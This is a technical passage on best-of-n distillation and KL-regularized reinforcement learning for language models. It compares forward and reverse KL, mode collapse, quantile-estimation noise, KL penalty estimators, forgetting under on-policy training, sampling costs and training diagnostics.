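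−E_{passing y∼π}[∇log π(y)] = −∇log P,

where P is the policy's pass rate. The step simply raises the pass rate, exactly as ordinary reinforcement learning without a KL penalty would. Nothing in it refers to π_ref, so forward KL no longer protects the variety of the original model.

In a small example, a prompt has two correct responses, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and one wrong response with probability 0.6, each with its own logit. Forward KL training on a fixed filtered target keeps the correct responses in their original ratio of 3 to 1. If the target moves at every step, the likelier correct response has a larger gradient, so it gains more at each step. By the time the policy is right 99% of the time, the ratio is about 24 to 1. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of collapse to the goal of maximizing expected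 reward, and argues that a KL penalty counteracts the collapse without removing its cause. The paper's remedy is to divide each reward by the probability of the outcome, which removes the advantage of outcomes that are already common.

Random sampling narrows the policy further. If the policy fitted K equally good samples exactly in each round, its expected Gini–Simpson index would be multiplied by 1 − 1/K each round. With K = 4, about 24% of the original index would remain after five rounds. A single gradient step moves the policy much less, so in practice the index falls far more slowly, but on average it never rises.

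*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* reports that entropy fell much more quickly with RAFT++ than with GRPO. RAFT++ trains only on the best-scoring responses and applies PPO's limits on update size. Both methods drew four responses to each of 1,024 mathematics problems per iteration, always from the latest policy. RAFT++ learned faster at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, final average accuracy was 53.9% with GRPO and 52.5% with RAFT++. On Llama-3.2-3B, it was 29.4% with GRPO and 27.5% with RAFT++.

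The paper attributes the difference to GRPO's use of incorrect responses, which keeps the policy exploring. Problems that the model already solves may also contribute. When all four responses to a problem are correct, GRPO makes no update, but RAFT++ still trains on them, which adds the random drift described above. However, loosening the upper limit on update size from 0.1 to 0.2 stabilized the entropy of RAFT++ on the Llama model and improved its later results.

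RAFT++ is supervised training on selected responses, so these results contradict the simple rule that forward KL preserves diversity, which holds only for a fixed target. How quickly the target moves also matters. Zucchet and Linderman trained Olmo 3 7B on chemistry questions to imitate a copy of itself that was given extra feedback about the task, so any entropy the student lost soon disappeared from the teacher as well. Entropy collapsed when the teacher was always the latest student, but not when the teacher's weights moved only 5% of the way towards the student's at each update. With reverse KL, it collapsed even with the slower teacher. J-BOND's anchor moves by 2% per update, which should help in the same way, although its target is best-of-2 rather than a model with extra information.

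### Whether the target matters more than the direction

Kruszewski and colleagues blame the divergence for lost diversity and regard the filtered target as sound. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the target itself is often at fault. With a KL penalty coefficient of β, the target of ordinary reinforcement learning gives two responses the ratio

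π(y₁)/π(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

At β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 makes one response 22,000 times as likely as another that started out equally likely. A policy that matched this target perfectly would have almost no variety, whichever divergence the developer used to train it.

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1, so the responses keep their reference proportions for every β. A correct solution that π_ref produces once in a million times stays a millionth as common as one it produces nearly always. GX-Chen and colleagues also count this as a failure, while Kruszewski and colleagues treat preserving those proportions as the goal, so they disagree partly about what diversity should mean.

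Best-of-n avoids the first problem because its target depends on the ranks of responses. If responses at the 95th and 90th percentiles start out equally likely, the target at n = 16 makes the higher-ranked one (0.95/0.90)^15 = 2.25 times as likely as the other, however far apart their scores are. Best-of-n still has the second problem, because it multiplies the probabilities of equally good responses by the same factor.

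GX-Chen and colleagues' solution, MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation), changes the reward. It picks a good response z that π_ref already produces often, and gives every other good response y the reward

r(z) + β·(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

The added reward exactly offsets the lower reference probability, so all good responses become equally likely under the target. The reported results show more diversity with no loss of quality, both for language models and for a model that designs molecules. *SAGE* (2026) also keeps the reverse KL and changes the target, by reshaping the reference distribution in the penalty, and reports improvements in both pass@1 and pass@k on difficult mathematics problems. Reverse KL is therefore compatible with wide coverage when the target itself spreads probability widely.

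The two positions apply to different stages of training. GX-Chen and colleagues' argument is about the policy that training would reach if it fully succeeded. In the Lean experiment, every α had the same target, and no policy came close to it. The target determines how much diversity is possible at the end, while the divergence and the length of training affect how much diversity the policy loses during training.

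### Penalties towards the reference policy

Many studies that compare forward and reverse KL use them for another purpose. A matching loss such as KL(π_BoN‖π) measures the distance to the distribution that the policy should learn. A reference penalty measures the distance to the starting model and is subtracted from the reward:

E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref), or E_π[r] − β·KL(π_ref‖π).

With the reverse KL penalty, maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing a reverse KL to a target distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with the forward KL penalty, the objective's gradient is not the gradient of a forward KL to any such target, so "mode-covering" may not describe the result.

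*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the optimal policy for each penalty. With the forward KL penalty it is

π(y) = β·π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)),

where λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. Under both penalties, responses with equal rewards keep their reference proportions. The penalties differ in how strongly they favor higher rewards. Suppose a prompt has two equally likely responses, with rewards of 1 and 0.9. The table shows how many times as likely the better one becomes.

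| β | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 200 |

For small β, the forward KL penalty leaves far more variety than the reverse KL penalty, but also more mistakes. With a pass-or-fail reward, β = 0.1 and a starting pass rate of 20%, the optimal policy fails 7.8% of the time under the forward KL penalty and 0.02% under the reverse KL penalty. Comparing the two penalties at the same β therefore also compares policies optimized to different degrees for the reward.

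Studies of these penalties disagree. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *The Choice of Divergence* that reinforcement learning often raises pass@1 while lowering pass@k. They argue that researchers have relied too heavily on reverse KL and neglected the other f-divergences, a broad family that includes forward KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), however, found that a reverse KL penalty worked better than a forward one for Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics. The paper's explanation is that forward KL probably kept entropy higher than was useful. The same effect can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether the developer cares about many attempts or one.

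*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found a clear advantage for forward KL, but its penalty pulls the policy towards a modified copy of the current policy instead of π_ref. The paper describes that copy as a rough guide. Forward KL only discourages the policy from dropping tokens that are plausible under the copy, while reverse KL also makes the policy imitate the copy's flaws. This argument wouldn't apply to π_BoN, because best-of-n distillation is meant to imitate that distribution.

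A developer can use both kinds of term at once. Adding γ·KL(π_ref‖π) to the forward KL matching loss has the same effect as the remedy that Ferbach and colleagues analyze, mixing reference responses into the selected data. The target becomes

(π_BoN + γ·π_ref)/(1 + γ).

At γ = 0.1, every response keeps at least one eleventh of its reference probability, so no solution disappears from the target. However, one response in eleven comes from π_ref without selection. With n = 16, this raises the share of responses with reward below the reference median from 1 in 65,536 to about 1 in 22.

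## Training stability and sampling cost

The main problem when training with reverse KL is error in the estimated reward quantiles, whereas with forward KL it is that the policy can drift with little change in the loss.

### Noise in the estimated quantile

Suppose the developer estimates u as the share of M reference responses that score no higher than y. The standard error of the estimated log u is about

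√((1−u)/(uM)),

and the reverse KL gradient multiplies it by n−1. The table shows the result.

| Reward quantile u | n = 8, M = 16 | n = 8, M = 200 | n = 100, M = 16 | n = 100, M = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.49 | 25 | 7.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.70 |

The factor n−1 multiplies the real differences between responses as well as the error, so an error of 25 is less serious than it looks. Across reference responses, (n−1)·log u has a standard deviation of n−1, so with M = 16 the error for a median response is a quarter of that standard deviation for any n. Optimizers such as Adam, which rescale gradients by their recent size, also cancel much of the common factor.

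The noise does more harm later, when the policy's responses are nearly all good and differ little in log u. For a policy that matches π_BoN, the scaled rewards have a standard deviation of (n−1)/n, just under 1. The average squared error is (n−1)/M, so with M = 16 the typical error is 0.66 for n = 8 and 2.5 for n = 100. As a rule of thumb, M should be at least as large as n, and preferably several times larger.

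If the developer draws fresh reference samples at every step, most of the error averages out over training. vBoN stores and reuses its samples, so a response gets the same wrong estimate every time it appears. Even with this error, a better response never gets a lower estimate than a worse one to the same prompt.

### Responses that beat no reference sample

The infinite rewards described earlier are common when M, the number of reference samples, is small. With M = 16, a response at quantile 0.05 beats none of the reference samples 44% of the time (0.95^16). At the start of training, an average of one response in M+1 beats none of them. A batch of 128 would therefore contain seven or eight such responses on average when M = 16, and a single one makes the batch's average return infinite.

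Drawing more samples helps with both problems, but slowly. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples, and at n = 100, matching the table's 1.75 would take about 3,200 samples per prompt. Zero estimates become rarer in proportion to M but never disappear. Counting the response itself as one of the samples fixes this with little extra compute, because the lowest possible estimate becomes 1/(M+1).

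Amini and colleagues fitted the curve −a·exp(−b·x) to their estimates, where x is a response's score. This curve is the log of the cumulative distribution function of a Gumbel distribution, a standard model for the largest of many random values, so it fits well only if reference scores roughly follow that distribution. Because the curve keeps rising, it can still distinguish between responses that beat every stored sample. But the reward then depends on the scores themselves and is no longer invariant to nonlinear rescalings.

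A learned quantile model, like the classifier that Sessa and colleagues tried, also avoids zero estimates. However, it requires training and running an extra network, and its errors can be systematic.

J-BOND's bounded reward stays finite even with only two samples, but its noise is larger than the differences between responses that it is meant to measure. For a median response, the reward has a standard deviation of 1.20, while the expected reward has a standard deviation of 0.83 across the anchor's responses. J-BOND therefore relies on averaging over large batches and many updates.

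### How many samples vBoN needs

Amini and colleagues tested the number of reference samples, M, on their film-review task. For each of 5,000 prompts, they used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the distribution of scores in M samples with that in 600. The test checks whether the largest gap between two estimated distributions is too big to be due to chance.

| M | Prompts with a significant difference | Expected by chance if the M samples were among the 600 |
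|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.14% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 4.02% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 1.14% | 1.1% |
| 200 | 0.06% | 0.1% |
| 250 | 0 | 0.03% |

Amini and colleagues conclude that the estimates stop changing after 250 samples. The test is weak evidence for this because both sets of samples come from the same model and prompt, so there is no real difference to find. If the two sets were separate, a test at the usual 5% level would report a difference for roughly 5% of prompts at any M. The last column, calculated from the large-sample formula for the test, fits the results much better than a constant 5%. The rate of reported differences therefore probably falls because the two sets increasingly overlap.

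The test also measures gaps in F, whereas the loss uses log F. Even with 250 samples, the estimate of log F for a response at the second percentile has a standard error of 0.44.

A second experiment is more informative because it measured the trained policies. With n = 10 and three random seeds per setting, larger M generally gave higher rewards and win rates, but M = 32 was already competitive. Preparing those samples took 10 minutes on one A100 GPU. By the rule above, the typical error near the target with M = 32 would be 0.53 at n = 10 and 1.8 at n = 100, so the result does not justify using so few samples for large n.

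### The KL penalty also needs an estimator

Reverse KL training includes the penalty KL(π‖π_ref), which developers estimate from the tokens the policy generates. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare two formulas. With r = π_ref/π for a token, they are

K1 = −log r and K3 = r − 1 − log r.

Both estimators match the divergence on average. K3 is never negative and usually varies less, so many developers prefer it. The code can either treat the estimate as a fixed number and subtract it from the reward, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. A correct estimate of the divergence can still give a wrong gradient, as the second column shows.

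| Formula and position | What the penalty reduces on average | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | KL(π‖π_ref) | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Nothing | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π_ref‖π) | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | KL(π_ref‖π) | Stable, but lower scores than K1 in the reward |

In the second column, KL(π_ref‖π) stands for the divergence between next-token predictions, summed over text written by the policy.

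Differentiating K1 gives ∇log π, which averages to zero over tokens sampled from the policy, so the penalty adds noise without pulling the policy towards the reference.

Using K3 in the reward is worse. Suppose a token has probability 0.1 under the reference and its probability under the policy has fallen to 0.001. K1 is then −4.6, so subtracting it from the reward encourages the token, as it should. K3 is 94.4, so subtracting it makes the token even rarer. The quantity in the table has no lower limit, because KL(π_ref‖π) grows without bound as the policy assigns less and less probability to tokens that the reference uses.

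Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with four penalty coefficients from 0.05 to 1. Every run with K3 in the reward collapsed to some degree. Of the two stable settings, K1 in the reward did better. At a coefficient of 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science questions outside the training domain, compared with 16% and 4% for Llama. Part of the advantage may arise because the two divergences allow different amounts of movement at the same coefficient, as the previous section explained.

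They also tested asynchronous training, in which the responses come from a copy of the policy several updates old. Training with no penalty term became unstable, and the two stable settings prevented this.

How the KL penalty is implemented matters more in best-of-n distillation, because the penalty is part of the divergence and n determines its coefficient, 1/(n−1). J-BOND uses the sound option, K1 in the reward, by subtracting log π − log π_anchor from the reward. A developer who adds a log-quantile reward to GRPO code may get K3 in the loss by default. For single-token responses, the optimal policy at n = 8 would then draw 5.4% of its responses from the lower half of the reference distribution by reward, compared with 0.4% for best-of-8. K1 in the loss would not keep the policy near π_ref at all.

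### Drift under forward KL

As an earlier example showed, forward KL barely penalizes text that the target almost never produces. To compare it with reverse KL, suppose a policy matches π_BoN except that it puts 5% of its probability on such text, with a total log-probability of −30 under the target. The forward KL is −log 0.95 = 0.05. The reverse KL is

0.95·log 0.95 + 0.05·(log 0.05 + 30) = 1.30.

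The gradients differ by the same factor. If a softmax policy gives this text a single score, forward KL pushes the score down in proportion to 0.05 and reverse KL in proportion to 1.29. Most of the reverse KL pressure comes from comparing π with π_ref, so it pushes the score down even if the reward model gives the text a high reward.

Supervised training on a new task often damages a model's other abilities. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the difference between supervised training and reinforcement learning as one between forward and reverse KL. This difference could explain the damage, but both divergences average over only the training prompts, and neither measures what happens to the model's answers on unrelated tasks. Two studies from 2025 make it possible to test this explanation.

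### Why on-policy training forgets less

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown). They measured the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, including mathematics and safety tests.

Self-SFT is the closest method to forward KL distillation from a fixed reference. It samples five responses per prompt from the starting model, keeps the correct ones and trains on them for two epochs. SFT instead uses correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. GRPO learns from responses sampled from the current model as it trains. The table gives the drop in percentage points for the two smallest models, with the estimated KL(π_ref‖π) in brackets.

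| Model and method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, Self-SFT | 6.9 (52) | 34.6 (39) | 25.3 (797) |
| Llama 1B, SFT | 26.2 (61) | 28.9 (48) | 24.2 (1,255) |
| Llama 1B, GRPO | 1.6 (2.6) | 0.3 (4.1) | −0.6 (71) |
| Qwen 1.5B, Self-SFT | 3.0 (25) | 14.0 (3.0) | 19.5 (896) |
| Qwen 1.5B, SFT | 6.2 (48) | 11.9 (9.2) | 29.5 (847) |
| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | 0.6 (1.5) | 0.5 (0.4) | 0.9 (35) |

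Self-SFT forgets far more than GRPO, even though all of its training data came from the starting model. Selecting correct answers can't by itself explain most of its KL(π_ref‖π) values. A policy that raised its pass rate to 99% but kept the original proportions among correct answers and among wrong ones would have a KL of at most log 100 ≈ 4.6, and five of the six Self-SFT values are well above that.

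The results so far fit the leakage calculation, but three further experiments by Chen and colleagues do not. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO hardly changed how much the model forgot, except in Llama models trained on IFEval. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective discourages the policy from moving away from π_ref as long as its answers are correct, yet it still forgot little. Models trained with REINFORCE, without GRPO's comparison between responses, also forgot little, although they learned less.

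The third experiment kept the supervised loss but regenerated the training data from the current model at the start of each epoch. This method, Iterative-SFT, is essentially RAFT with a correctness filter. On IFEval and MMLU, it matched or exceeded the accuracy of SFT, approximately, with little or no more forgetting than GRPO. Each epoch still minimizes a forward KL, so the direction of the divergence cannot be the main cause of the forgetting. Using on-policy data, sampled from the current model or a recent version of it, matters more.

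Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, reached the same conclusion by comparing four losses on science questions. Two used on-policy responses and two fixed data. Within each pair, one loss used wrong answers as well as right ones. Models trained with either on-policy loss forgot little, even when the loss used only correct answers.

They attribute the result to how far the policy moves from the starting model. Many different policies can solve a new task, and on-policy training tends to find one close to the starting model because each step only reweights responses the model already gives. In a small image-classification experiment, KL(π_ref‖π) on the new task predicted forgetting almost perfectly (R² = 0.96). The fit was looser in language models (R² = 0.71). When they trained the classifier on labels chosen to minimize this KL, supervised training caused even less forgetting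 than reinforcement learning.

This is puzzling for best-of-n distillation. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that filtering out a model's incorrect responses gives the closest distribution to that model, in KL(π‖π_ref), among all those that are always correct. Self-SFT trains towards this distribution, so it should cause very little forgetting, yet it causes a great deal. The most likely explanation is that the policy never reaches its target. It trains on at most five responses per prompt, makes only two passes over them, and takes large steps. In one comparison, lowering the learning rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ reduced forgetting, but the model did not reach the same accuracy even after ten epochs.

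KL divergence from the starting model is also an imperfect predictor of forgetting. Across all their models, methods and tasks, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two. Training Llama 1B on Countdown with GRPO produced a KL of 71 with no loss of accuracy on other tasks, while training Qwen on MMLU with Self-SFT produced a KL of only 3.0 but lowered accuracy on other tasks by 14 points.

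Chen and colleagues got a different result with a simulated policy that had two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Reverse KL shifted the new-task peak as needed and left the old peak almost unchanged, while forward KL took probability from the old peak. With a single peak, forward KL caused slightly less forgetting. The two-peak comparison is uneven because forward KL used a learning rate 15 times as high. At the lower rate, it failed to learn the new task.

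For best-of-n distillation, these studies favor drawing new winners during training over using a stored set, although the target then changes as the model trains. J-BOND takes this approach in both halves of its loss, since its anchor follows the policy closely. Forgetting may also be milder than in the table, because developers usually distill on varied conversational prompts rather than one narrow task. Neither study trained towards a best-of-n target with a reward model. In robot control, *FASTER* (Dong, Swerdlow and colleagues, 2026) found that distilling the best of several sampled actions did substantially worse than its own method, and attributed this to the scoring model, which kept changing during training.

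### What each method has to generate

Generating text is usually the slowest part of training, so the number of responses generated per prompt is a reasonable measure of training time. Supervised training needs n reference responses for each best-of-n winner, vBoN needs M reference responses once plus one policy response per update, and J-BOND needs three responses per update.

The cheapest method therefore depends on how often training returns to the same prompt. The table uses n = 8 and M = 200.

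| Method | 1 visit | 10 visits | 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one stored winner | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Supervised, new winner each visit | 8 | 80 | 800 |
| vBoN | 201 | 210 | 300 |
| J-BOND | 3 | 30 | 300 |

vBoN becomes cheaper than J-BOND after M/2 visits to a prompt, which is 100 visits with M = 200 but only 16 with M = 32. It becomes cheaper than drawing new winners after M/(n−1) visits, or about 29 here. At n = 100 that takes only three visits.

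These counts don't reflect some of vBoN's advantages. Its reference samples do not depend on the policy, so a developer can generate them in parallel with fast inference software. Amini and colleagues found that the training loop itself then took no longer than ordinary PPO. Sharing the samples between runs further reduces the sampling needed per run. In the film-review experiment, 200 samples per prompt spread over the 33 vBoN runs come to about six per prompt per run. J-BOND must generate new anchor responses in every run because each run's anchor is different.

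Using the stored winner takes by far the least compute and is closest to Self-SFT, with the same risks of memorization and drift. Drawing new winners from the fixed reference reduces memorization, but the data still become less on-policy as the policy moves away from π_ref.

### Signs of trouble

The formulas for π_BoN show what several simple measurements should look like if training works. The most useful measurement for forward KL is log π(y) − log π_ref(y), calculated for each response sampled from the trained policy. Best-of-n never makes a response more than n times as likely as it is under π_ref, so any value above log n, or 2.08 at n = 8, means that the policy overproduces that response.

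| Loss | What to measure | If the policy matches its target | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | log π − log π_ref on the policy's own responses | At most log n | Higher values, from drift |
| Forward KL | Loss on winners for unseen prompts | Close to the training loss | Rises while the training loss falls, from memorization |
| Reverse KL | Share of responses that beat no reference sample | Almost zero | Stays near 1/(M+1), or rewards become infinite |
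| Reverse KL | Share that beat every reference sample | n/(n+M) | Much higher, so the reward no longer separates good responses |
| J-BOND | Share of responses that receive the penalty | About one in six | Close to zero, so the reverse KL half has little signal |
| Best-versus-worst pairs | Log-probability of the best response | Higher than under π_ref | Falls along with that of the worst, often as responses grow longer |

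Entropy is worth recording under every loss, for the reasons in the previous section. These measurements cover only prompts in the training set, so detecting forgetting also requires regular tests on unrelated tasks.

J-BOND has no fixed end point, so the policy's distance from π_ref keeps growing. Sessa and colleagues found that this distance grew roughly linearly on Gemma 7B, which makes a sudden acceleration easy to spot. The developer can then slow the anchor or increase the extra penalty γ. In tests on Gemma 2B, moving the anchor 10% of the way towards the policy at each update raised the reward faster than moving it 1%. Raising γ from 0 to 2 slowed the policy's movement away from π_ref and improved the trade-off between reward and KL.
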